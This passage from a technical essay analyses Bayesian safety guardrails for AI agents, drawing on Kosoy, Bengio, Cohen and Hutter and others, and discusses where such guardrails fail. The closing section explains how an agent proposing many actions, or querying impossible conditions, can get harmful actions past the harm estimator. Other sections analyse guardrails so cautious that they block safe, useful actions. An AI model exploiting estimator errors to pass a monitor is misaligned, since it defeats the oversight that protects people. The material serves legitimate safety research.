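- The reward is a convex function of the outcome, with a limited slope.
- A hypothesis corresponds to a point in a space with $D$ dimensions, whose coordinates enter the equations linearly.

Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $\sqrt{T}$, the regret is then at most of order

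$$\frac{R}{\sigma}\, D^2\, W^{5/6} \sqrt{T}$$

$W$ is the number of independent equations, and $R$ measures how badly scaled they are. The number $\sigma$ is smaller when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the space of outcomes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so there can be infinitely many. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Regret grows only logarithmically if there is a gap. This means that whenever an inferior action is optimal under an over-optimistic hypothesis, that hypothesis's predictions for the action differ from the true hypothesis's by at least a fixed amount.

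The ban on inequalities matters for safety because people would naturally write safety hypotheses as inequalities, such as "the probability of harm is at most 0.05". Kosoy shows that hypotheses of this general form can be very slow to learn. In one family, each hypothesis places the average outcome on one side of a plane, and any learner's regret over $T$ rounds grows at least like $T^{(n-3)/(n-1)}$ in $n$ dimensions. With $n = 21$ the exponent is 0.9, and at that rate, halving the average regret per round takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

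Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor $D^2$ to $D$ and extend the theory to agents whose actions change the state of their surroundings. Each action leads to a credal set over next states and rewards. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{n^3 k T}$, again ignoring logarithms and assuming the total reward in an episode is bounded. The previous bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

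Kosoy and Pathak provide an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball. The agent plays one action repeatedly and tracks how far the average outcome strays from what it has learned so far. When the discrepancy becomes large enough, it updates and chooses again. Only about $\log T$ such blocks can occur, because each one adds a substantial amount of information. For a tuning parameter $\lambda$, each block costs about $\lambda$ and each round costs a further $1/\lambda$, for a total of roughly

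$$\lambda \log T + \frac{T}{\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is a lower bound.

The usual alternative is an *agnostic* guarantee, which holds without assumptions about the world and compares the agent with the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are often impossible when the class is infinite, and usually require an impractical amount of data when the agent changes its surroundings. Partial hypotheses avoid these problems because their guarantees are weaker.

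### Warnings that routine tests cannot remove

An agent with partial hypotheses needs a way to learn which ones are true. Appel and Kosoy's method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor whose wealth serves as its weight, and the market produces a single forecast $m$ for each action. Let $\mu_h$ be the distribution in $h(a)$ that is closest to $m$. After outcome $o$, the method multiplies the weight of $h$ by

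$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_h(o)}{m(o)}} + D_H^2(m, \mu_h)$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure between 0 and 1 of how much two distributions differ. If $m$ is already in the set, then $\mu_h = m$ and the factor is exactly 1.

In the bit example, suppose the market gives 1 a probability of 0.7 on an even day. The hypothesis that gives it 0.9 gains 17 per cent of its weight if the bit is 1 and loses 39 per cent if it is 0. Since 0.9 is the correct probability, the hypothesis's weight grows by 11 per cent on average. Its weight doesn't change on odd days.

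The plant's managers could use the same idea to keep a warning from being dropped. Suppose that, at the higher temperature, batches that test positive cause harm with probability 0.52 and batches that test negative do so with probability 0.08. Hypothesis F contains only these two conditional probabilities and leaves the rate of positive tests open. Half of the tests are in fact positive, so the overall probability of harm is 0.30, which is the true value. The product rule dropped B because B predicted the wrong rate of positive tests. F doesn't predict that rate, so routine tests can't count against it, however many are run.

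Before testing a batch, the managers would act on the highest harm probability in F, 0.52, and refuse. After a negative test, they would act on 0.08 and approve. Leaving routine tests out of the score would also have preserved the warning, but F still uses each test result to judge the batch tested. Kosoy gives a medical example with the same structure, in which studies have established how a treatment affects one symptom and how a second depends on the others, while a third is too poorly understood to predict.

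However, keeping F doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. The algorithms behind the regret bounds are pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic between hypotheses. They tend to try the action recommended by whichever surviving hypothesis has the highest maximin value, because doing so either yields that value or shows that the hypothesis is false. If the higher temperature were safe and profitable under another hypothesis in the class, the agent would probably try it. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over 10,000 rounds allows a loss of about 100 rounds' worth of reward, before constants, so the bound could permit a single explosion if the resulting loss is on the same bounded scale.

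A guardrail needs pessimism at both levels, which connects the theory to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues. They list as an open problem how to derive harm bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. A complete theory of the evidence would generally be too large to use in the calculations. Partial explanations might also remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to a single model that is right about everything.

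Appel and Kosoy's analysis suggests what such a bound could look like. For a finite class of $N$ hypotheses, they prove that the total squared distance from the market's forecasts to a true hypothesis's sets, averaged over the agent's choice of actions, stays below $\ln(2N/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,024 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 9.9, however many rounds there are. A guardrail could retain every hypothesis whose total is below the limit and use the highest harm probability in any of their sets as its estimate. With probability at least 0.9, the retained hypotheses would include a true one, so the estimate would be at least the true harm probability for every action. This would be a plausible-set rule for partial hypotheses, and the hypothesis that protects the managers would need to be right only about what it restricts.

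### Vague, missing and contrived hypotheses

A set that contains every distribution is always true but guarantees nothing. Even under F, the estimated risk of an untested batch is 0.52, when the true risk is 0.30. An agent that maximises reward can reduce this problem by including precise hypotheses alongside vague ones, because its guarantee refers to the true hypothesis with the highest value. This doesn't work for a guardrail, because its estimate is the maximum over all the remaining hypotheses. Adding a true and precise hypothesis doesn't lower that maximum, so the estimate falls only when data eliminate the vague ones.

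The truth must still lie in one of the sets. If positive batches caused harm with probability 0.70, F would be false, and routine tests would never reveal it. But the assumption is much weaker than before, since F can be true whatever the rate of positive tests. Appel and Kosoy point out that realistic approximations tend to hold in some situations and fail in others. A partial hypothesis can accommodate this by constraining only the situations where an approximation is known to work. The managers could widen F's probabilities into ranges to be safer, but ranges are inequalities, which can slow learning.

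Someone must also choose the hypotheses and their initial weights. Appel and Kosoy give every hypothesis the same weight, which seems fairly harmless for prediction because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many raise it by 2.3. The choice matters far more for a guardrail. A partial hypothesis could allow any test results but make harm certain for the next untried action. No routine data can count against it or against F. A false alarm written as a complete hypothesis had to predict the data well, but this one predicts nothing until someone takes the action. It is also short, so a prior that favours simplicity would hardly penalise it. An optimistic learner could safely ignore this hypothesis because its maximin value is low, but a guardrail that admitted it would block everything new. Partial hypotheses thus seem best suited to a list on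 which each warning has a stated reason, such as F's two measured probabilities.

Computation is a further obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak prove that their efficient special case is close to the limit of what is possible. If the outcomes form a *simplex* (the space of probabilities over a finite list), or if the actions fill a general polytope instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the action with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

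A guardrail avoids part of this difficulty because somebody else proposes the action. When a hypothesis consists of linear equations on a finite list of probabilities, finding the highest probability of harm it allows for a given action is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The guardrail must still search all the surviving hypotheses for the one that gives the highest value.

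## What caution costs an agent that learns by acting

A guardrail that keeps many hypotheses will often keep one under which a safe action looks dangerous. When the guardrail refuses that action, an agent that learns by acting loses the reward and never sees the result that would have shown the action to be safe.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on the simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden pattern determines which of the arms' ten visible features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely, updates these probabilities after every reward, and tends to choose the arms with the highest expected reward.

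If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

Four guardrails each reject an arm when their estimate of its probability of exploding exceeds a threshold. They use the product rule, the plausible-set rule, the posterior average and, for comparison, the true pattern, which no real guardrail would know. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and report the following:

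| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True pattern | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.10 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low thresholds, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true pattern |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low |
| Plausible set, middling $\alpha$ | Close to the posterior average | Close to the posterior average |
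| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions reduce it at a threshold of 0.10 |
| Product rule | Few | Low |

Even the guardrail with access to the truth allows many explosions at a threshold of 0.10, because the threshold applies to each action separately. If every action carried a 0.10 risk of explosion, 93 per cent of 25-step episodes would end in one.

The product rule and the plausible set with a small $\alpha$ reject almost everything, and a calculation for the first step shows why. Bengio and colleagues set the explosion limit at the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1 over all possible machines. For an arm with five features, the probability of an explosion averages 0.14 over the patterns, but it is 0.81 if all five features yield reward. Before the first reward, every pattern has the same weight, so the product rule selects the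 most pessimistic one. A plausible set with $\alpha$ below 1/1,024 contains all the patterns, so it gives the same answer.

At a threshold of 0.10, both rules therefore allow only arms with two features or fewer. About 57 per cent of machines have no such arm, and on those machines the episode ends before the agent acts. The posterior average allows arms with up to four features and rejects all ten arms on only about 1 per cent of machines.

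A large $\alpha$ has the opposite problem. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the plausible set initially contains only ten of the 1,024 equally probable patterns, and which ten depends on how the program breaks ties.

In a second test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and Bengio and colleagues counted how often the plausible-set estimate was at least the true probability of harm. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true probability of harm was 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually made the estimate too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so it would be a poor reason to trust the guardrail.

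With equal priors on 1,024 patterns, a 90 per cent guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.0001, and the guardrail then initially uses the worst case over every pattern. At the intermediate values of $\alpha$ that leave the agent some freedom, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the results give no clear reason to prefer the guardrail to averaging. But the simulation's design favours averaging, because it draws the true pattern from the agent's own prior, which makes the average correctly calibrated. How the rules compare when every hypothesis is false remains untested.

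### False fears that persist

The agent in the simulation gets new information whenever the guardrail allows an arm, but an agent that refuses an action outright learns nothing from it. Suppose that A and B now make the same predictions about the chemical plant's routine tests, so both keep a weight of one half, and that A correctly puts the probability of harm at the higher temperature at 0.001. The product rule gives B's estimate, 0.40, so the managers refuse. Twelve trials without harm would be enough for the rule to drop B, and the chance of any harm in those trials is only about 1.2 per cent, but B keeps its weight because the rule prevents the first trial.

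Averaging can trap the agent in the same way, but less easily. The average would allow a trial once B's weight was below about 1 in 4, whereas the product rule would allow one only once it was below about 1 in 400. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which a learner that always assumed the worst did more harm than good.

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is limiting how far a guardrail can overestimate harm. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

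### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter had already designed such an agent in 2020. It collects the most probable hypotheses until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. At any step it can instead let a mentor choose the action. The mentor might be a person or an existing policy that people consider safe.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy at random from its posteriors. It calculates $X$, the long-run reward if that mentor acted in that world, and $Y$, the highest worst-case reward it can get by itself. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent defers if

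$$X > Y + Z$$

where $Z$ is a positive random number, or if $Y = 0$. For instance, if $Z$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the agent draws $X = 0.8$ when $Y = 0.5$, it defers with probability 0.15. The more the mentor might improve on the agent's own plan, the more often the agent asks.

Cohen and Hutter's analysis rests on a lemma about the hypotheses in the top group. If one hypothesis in the class is true, then for any $\beta$ below 1, the predictions of every hypothesis in the group converge to the truth with probability one, even if the group still contains many hypotheses. More precisely, the largest difference between the probability that any of them assigns to a future event and the true probability tends to zero. This happens because each hypothesis in the class either comes to agree with the truth or loses all its weight.

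The lemma covers only what happens under the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent never tries the higher temperature, A and B can make the same predictions about everything it sees but different ones about what that temperature would do. Deferring to the mentor helps because the agent then sees the results of the mentor's actions as well as its own.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that, with probability one, the long-run value of the agent's own policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, to any desired accuracy, while the probability of deferring tends to zero. They argue by contradiction. If some plausible hypotheses always implied that the mentor would do much better than the agent, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability. It would then see the mentor's policy often enough for even its pessimistic hypotheses to predict the results accurately, and it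 could get nearly as much reward by copying the mentor, which contradicts the assumption.

The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half of the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over the mentor. If the mentor never tries the higher temperature, the agent may never try it either, so the theorem only ensures that the agent won't end up more over-cautious than the mentor.

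The results also don't establish how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general bound on lost reward is possible, because some environments contain traps from which an agent can never recover. They cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that gives a finite bound when the agent has an expert mentor and the true model belongs to a finite set of simpler models.

### Avoiding anything unprecedented

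Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be an event that a program could recognise from the history and the agent's next action. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,P(h^*)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even know what it is.

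The proof uses a copy of the true hypothesis with one added clause that makes all rewards zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the copy fits the data exactly as well as the original, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in the top group, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The agent then chooses something else, or defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

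As noted earlier, a plausible set that retains copies of this kind blocks many harmless actions. Here the copies protect the agent, but they don't distinguish harmful events from harmless ones. An agent cautious enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will also avoid equally simple unprecedented successes until the mentor demonstrates them.

The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the added clause takes ten bits, each of which halves the prior, a 95 per cent guarantee needs $\beta$ above 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, so that the true hypothesis can gain weight before the agent takes over. Raising that weight to 0.5 would reduce the required $\beta$ to about 0.99998. More data can't raise $c_E$, because the original hypothesis and its copy make the same predictions until $E$ happens.

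The theorems need several assumptions:

- The class is countable and contains the true hypothesis about the world, and a second countable class contains the mentor's actual policy. Both have priors above zero.
- Rewards are bounded, and the rewards that the agent really receives never fall below some positive amount.
- For the safety theorem, the class contains every hypothesis up to some level of computational complexity, including the copies with added clauses, and a program can recognise $E$ within a related limit.
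- To conclude that a disaster never happens at all, one must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

The agent is also an idealisation, because calculating its posterior is impractical for any rich class.

The safety theorem depends less than the other guarantees on the truth being in the class. Any hypothesis with a copy in the top group deters the agent from causing $E$, whether or not that hypothesis is true. The proof uses the truth only to ensure that some hypothesis always keeps enough weight. In a finite class of $N$ hypotheses with equal priors, the leading hypothesis always has weight at least $1/N$. If the class contains a copy of every member, any $\beta$ above $1 - 1/N$ keeps the leading hypothesis's copy in the top group, even if every hypothesis is false.

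The results about reward have no such substitute. If every hypothesis is false, the top group may never learn to predict the effects of the mentor's actions, and the agent may defer indefinitely or stop deferring too soon.

### When actions determine which hypothesis fits best

For an agent with a misspecified class, the closest hypothesis can depend on what the agent does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can end up. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the proportion of the time that it takes action $a$. The distance of hypothesis $h$ from the truth is then

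$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,h(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

so errors about rare actions count for little, and errors about actions never taken don't count at all. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs give weight only to hypotheses that minimise this distance for that behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

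In one of their examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and her feedback has no effect. She doesn't allow for regression to the mean. Under all her hypotheses, the second score equals the first plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. She wants a high second score but dislikes being dishonest. Suppose that praising a below-average score or criticising an above-average one carries a penalty of twice that score's distance from the average.

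If she starts out honest, she criticises every score below 0 and praises every score above it. Scores then rise by 0.80 on average after criticism, because they were low to begin with, and fall by 0.80 after praise. Under the best-fitting hypothesis, criticism therefore looks 1.60 better than praise, which outweighs the penalty for dishonesty at any score below 0.80. So she also starts criticising students who score between 0 and 0.80, which changes the averages and makes her harsher still.

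The process settles when she criticises every score below about 0.88. She then criticises 81 per cent of all students, including 62 per cent of those who did better than average. Scores rise by 0.33 on average after criticism and fall by 1.43 after praise. These are exactly the effects she believes in, and new students will keep producing the same averages, so her posterior becomes ever more certain. She loses about 0.26 per student by being dishonest and gains nothing from it.

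Choosing among her hypotheses more cautiously wouldn't correct this once the posterior has concentrated, because none of them allows for regression to the mean. She could discover the mistake by plotting second scores against first scores. Her model predicts that they rise together, but they are unrelated.

### Whether fear of error helps

Formenti studies players who do suspect that their hypotheses are wrong. In his self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification, each player holds a set of hypotheses about what the others do and evaluates actions with the penalised criteria of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. Every hypothesis in the set must exactly predict the feedback the player's own action produces. The instructor's beliefs would fail this test, since her best hypothesis mispredicts the scores. But a player can hold a false hypothesis about an action she never takes indefinitely,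 because her feedback never contradicts it.

Players can rule out fewer false hypotheses when feedback is less informative. Formenti proves that making feedback less informative therefore never removes an equilibrium.

The effect of more caution depends on the kind of caution. Suppose the plant's current process is worth 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The managers could switch to one of two new catalysts, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, but they don't know which is which, and running the current process won't tell them. Whatever probabilities they assign, at least one catalyst has an expected value of 0.50 or more. Managers who maximise expected value will therefore try a catalyst and learn which one is better. Managers who take the worst case over both hypotheses value each catalyst at 0, so they keep the current process permanently.

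This agrees with a general result that Formenti extends from Battigalli and colleagues (2015). When players observe their own payoffs and are averse only to ambiguity about which hypothesis is right, more aversion never removes an equilibrium and can add new ones. The familiar action has the same value under every hypothesis that the feedback has not ruled out, so aversion makes only the alternatives look worse. Whether the managers' caution does real harm depends on what a value of 0 means. They are giving up a large permanent gain to avoid a small loss if the wrong catalyst spoils one batch, but they may be right to refuse if it destroys the plant.

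Players who fear that each of their hypotheses is inaccurate can instead abandon a familiar action. In Formenti's example, a player can take a sure 0.50 or choose a risky action that pays 1 if another player cooperates and 0 otherwise. The other player always cooperates, and the first player sees this and believes it. To be cautious, the first player values the risky action as if an adversary could lower the probability of cooperation from 1 to $p$ at a penalty of $\lambda(1-p)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the risky action is still worth 0.75, so the player continues to choose it. With the more cautious setting $\lambda = 0.3$, it is worth only 0.30, so the player switches to the sure payment. The player's beliefs were correct and the evidence for them was complete, so the extra caution brought no benefit and reduced the payoff from 1 to 0.50.

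A KL penalty wouldn't cause this loss, because the adversary can't make an outcome possible if the hypothesis gives it zero probability. Formenti also considers an adversary who may change only what the player's feedback could not reveal. If players observe their payoffs, this adversary can't lower the value of any action below its expected value under a given hypothesis. Then only ambiguity about the hypotheses matters, and more aversion can again only add equilibria.

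So fear of misspecification doesn't reliably correct false beliefs. It may lead an agent to abandon a familiar action, but it can do so even when the action is good and the agent's beliefs are true. The trap disappears under one strong condition. Formenti shows that if players observe their payoffs and their feedback reveals the same things whatever they do, ambiguity aversion adds no equilibria beyond the ordinary Nash equilibria. To meet this condition, the managers would have to be able to learn about the catalysts without using them in the plant.

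### Choosing informative tests

An agent that can't learn everything by watching can choose informative tests. The usual measure of a test's value is its *expected information gain*, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over the possible results. If the managers give equal weight to the original versions of A and B, a routine test has an expected gain of about 0.004 nats. A trial of the higher temperature has an expected gain of 0.16 nats, about forty times as much.

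These figures assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes choosing the test with the highest worst-case gain when an adversary can change the joint distribution of parameters and results within a KL limit. The best response to this adversary is to use a power posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. When the limit is small, the worst-case gain is approximately the ordinary expected gain minus a penalty for how much the gain varies.

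Abdulsamad and colleagues tried this on two simulated problems with misspecified models. In a linear regression whose noise had heavier tails than the model assumed, choosing the design well gave most of the benefit. With the ordinary posterior, the typical error in the estimates was 0.68 for random designs and 0.26 for the best design. Lowering the power to 0.056 reduced the error for the best design only to 0.25. In a comparison of two product variants, where the results varied more than the model assumed, the error fell from 0.106 with the ordinary method to 0.071 with a power of 0.115.

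The robust design may not test the option that a cautious decision-maker is worried about. The ordinary method assigned 41 of 100 people to the first of the two variants, while the robust method assigned nobody to it at any of the five powers tested between 0.011 and 0.147. Its average error was lower than the ordinary method's at all but the lowest of these powers, but the experiment provided no data about the first variant.

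Expected information gain also does not account for safety. By this measure, the managers should choose the trial of the higher temperature, which is the action the guardrail exists to check. They would first have to rule out tests that are too dangerous, using the same disputed harm probabilities. They could avoid relying on those probabilities by testing a small-scale copy of the plant, provided that a failure there would do little damage and they had good reason to think the copy behaved like the full-sized plant.

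## Finding the cautious hypothesis with approximate computation

All the rules for choosing a cautious hypothesis depend on posterior weights. The examples so far have had few enough hypotheses to calculate these weights exactly, and Bengio calls the exploding slot machine a toy setting where this is possible. A class broad enough to contain the truth about a complicated world is usually far too large for exact calculation. There are about $10^{30}$ programs exactly 100 bits long, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. A practical guardrail would therefore use an approximate posterior, in which only hypotheses that some search has found have noticeable weight.

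Approximate computation can cause the same problems as misspecification even when the class contains the true hypothesis. The earlier guarantees limit how much of its exact posterior weight the true hypothesis is likely to lose, but if the search never finds that hypothesis, its approximate weight is practically zero, and the rules behave as if it weren't in the class.

### Missing, spurious and misweighted hypotheses

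An approximate posterior can miss plausible hypotheses, include ones the data don't support, or find the right hypotheses but get their weights slightly wrong. Bengio considers missing a plausible hypothesis the most serious of these errors, because it can make a system confidently wrong about harm. The table shows how each error affects the example with hypotheses A, B and C, where the decision-maker refuses any action with a harm probability above 0.10.

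| Approximate posterior | Product rule | Plausible set, $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C missing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B and C missing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Spurious D added, weight 0.05, harm 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spurious E added, weight 0.40, harm 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| C's weight put at 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C's weight put at 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

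Bengio argues that spurious hypotheses alone wouldn't be too worrying, because they would make the system refuse more than it should while the correct hypothesis stayed under consideration. This is true of D, but E makes the product rule approve the action, because E's large weight gives it the largest product even though its harm probability is low. A plausible set is safer here, unless the spurious hypotheses take so much weight that the true one falls below the cut-off.

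Spurious hypotheses are also easier to correct, because whenever the approximation produces one, a program can check it against the data and reduce its weight. The same check reveals small errors in the weights, and Bengio suggests using the size of these errors to put confidence intervals around the estimates.

### Weights and the search for a maximum

A guardrail has to estimate the posterior weights and then find a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic about the proposed action. The sum over the whole class in Bayes' rule usually makes the exact weights impossible to calculate. The product rule can compare hypotheses without this sum, because the sum is the same for all of them, but it still requires searching the whole class for the maximum product for every action. Bengio's 2024 proposal does need the sum, because it rejects an action if the product of weight and harm probability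 exceeds a fixed threshold for any hypothesis.

Even the likelihood of a single hypothesis can be hard to calculate, because a hypothesis often leaves open many details that affect the data, and the calculation has to sum over all their possible values. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose approximating such sums with a neural network, which they expect to underestimate the likelihood of theories that need a lot of computation. For example, the equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but working out their predictions takes too much computation, so the approximate posterior would favour cruder theories from chemistry. This is sensible for everyday predictions, but it means that a hypothesis that fits the data well, such as a detailed and correct account of a rare danger, could lose weight because its likelihood is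 hard to compute.

### Sampling hypotheses

*Monte Carlo* methods draw hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior weights. They work well for estimating averages. In the example, 1,000 draws estimate the average harm probability of 0.051 with a standard error of about 0.005. Finding every plausible hypothesis takes more draws when some have small weights. It takes about 150 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing C at least once, and about 30,000 for a hypothesis with a weight of 0.0001. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior.

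Producing the draws is also difficult. The standard method, *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, moves in steps between similar hypotheses and usually rejects steps that make the fit much worse. If two good hypotheses are separated by intermediate ones that are 20 nats worse, a common version of the method accepts a step to one of these about once in 500 million attempts. It can therefore spend a very long time near one good hypothesis without reaching the other.

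*Amortised inference* instead trains a neural network to produce hypotheses with roughly the right probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then answer many queries quickly. Bengio and his co-authors favour *generative flow networks* (GFlowNets), which build a hypothesis piece by piece. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to lines of reasoning about images. It describes the aim as sampling objects in proportion to their scores, which need not add up to one. For a posterior, the score is the prior times the likelihood.

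When there is only one way to reach each partial hypothesis $s$, the network learns a "flow" $F(s)$ and a probability $\pi(s' \mid s)$ of extending $s$ to $s'$ that satisfy

$$F(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s) = F(s')$$

The flow of a complete hypothesis is its score. In the example, the scores of A, B and C are in the ratio 45 to 4 to 1. Suppose the network first chooses between "A" and "not A", and after "not A" chooses between B and C. The correct flows are 50 at the start, 45 for "A" and 5 for "not A". With these flows, the network chooses "not A" with probability 0.10 and then C with probability 0.20, which gives C its posterior weight of 0.02. If the equation holds everywhere, the network samples from the exact posterior without a separate calculation of the sum over the class.

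### Why samples don't reveal what is missing

Suppose the network has never built C. It could learn a flow of 49 at the start, 45 for "A" and 4 for "not A", and always choose B after "not A". The equation then holds exactly for every hypothesis the network produces, so training on its own samples would show no error, however many it drew. Only building C would reveal the mistake, because the network gives C a flow of 0 but C's score is 1.

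Some training methods also penalise missing hypotheses very little. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) trains a network to infer short programs that explain pairs of observations, using a standard objective, the evidence lower bound. An approximate posterior $q$ falls short of this objective's maximum by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid D))$. In the example, the shortfall is 0.02 nats if $q$ leaves out C and 0.11 nats if it leaves out both B and C, provided the remaining weights keep their proportions. The shortfall is infinite if $q$ gives any weight to a hypothesis that the data rule out. The objective therefore penalises spurious hypotheses heavily and missing ones lightly, whereas a guardrail needs the opposite.

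Confidence intervals don't solve this problem either. If the approximation omits B and C, every sampled hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.01, so the Monte Carlo interval has zero width. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues use *computational uncertainty* to mean uncertainty that more computation could reduce. They expect methods for estimating prediction errors to help when the network has learned roughly the right theory but has some details wrong. For theories it has never found, they compare training to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all.

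One remedy is to draw training examples from a more exploratory sampler, which tries hypotheses that the network gives little probability. Exploring hypotheses does not require anyone to take a dangerous action. Another remedy is to make the system evaluate every theory in the scientific literature. Bengio argues that the system could then miss only theories that humans have also missed. Published theories would have an advantage in the prior, because a reference to a paper is shorter than a full description of a new theory. Evaluating the literature would protect against neglecting published dangers, such as heat damage to the chemical plant's equipment, but not against dangers nobody has thought of.

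### Looking for hypotheses that predict harm

A more efficient way to find warnings is to sample hypotheses on the assumption that the action causes harm:

$$P(h \mid H=1, a, D) = \frac{P(h \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid a, h, D)}{\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid a, h', D)}$$

Bengio compares this to how a plausible disaster sometimes comes to mind and makes a person hesitate. In the example, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.18, 0.47 and 0.35. Ten ordinary draws miss C about 82 per cent of the time, but ten draws from this distribution miss it about 1 per cent. The product rule always selects the most probable hypothesis in this distribution.

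*Low-temperature* sampling concentrates the draws further by raising each probability to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1, and rescaling. At $T = 0.25$, B's share rises from 0.47 to 0.75, and at $T = 0.1$ it is 0.95. A low temperature helps the search find the best hypothesis within reach, but also makes it less likely to leave the region it has already sampled. *Annealing* starts at a higher temperature and lowers it gradually, so that the search explores before settling. Bengio and colleagues suggest combining these techniques with amortised inference, but list an efficient search for the cautious hypothesis as an open problem.

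A failed search doesn't prove that no dangerous hypothesis exists. Bengio would prefer a mathematical certificate, an approach his collaborator David Dalrymple has proposed exploring. One technique, *branch and bound*, divides the class into groups, calculates an upper limit on the product of weight and harm probability in each group, and subdivides any group whose limit is too high.

Suppose the hypotheses are programs, each extra bit halves the prior, and the threshold for the product is 0.01. After 100 routine tests at the plant, half of them positive, a certificate could rule out every program more than about 108 bits longer than A's, because its product would be below the threshold even if it fitted the data perfectly and made harm certain. The certificate would still have to account for all the shorter programs, which could number more than $10^{32}$.

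### Actions that pass because of an error

An estimator that is accurate for typical actions may fail when an agent chooses which actions to propose. Suppose 10,000 profitable actions each have a true harm probability of 0.30, and the estimator has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of putting each one below the guardrail's threshold of 0.10. The guardrail would almost always refuse an action chosen at random from this set, but an agent that searches all 10,000 has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes.

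Training that rewards profitable, approved actions will tend to favour actions whose harm the estimator understates, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes a similar problem with reward, in which an agent that plans with an overconfident model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

They suggest setting a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain and using more computation for difficult queries. They would also reject queries that assume something impossible or extremely improbable. A conditional probability is a ratio, which becomes zero divided by zero when the condition has probability zero. Training then does not constrain the network's answer, and an agent could exploit this.

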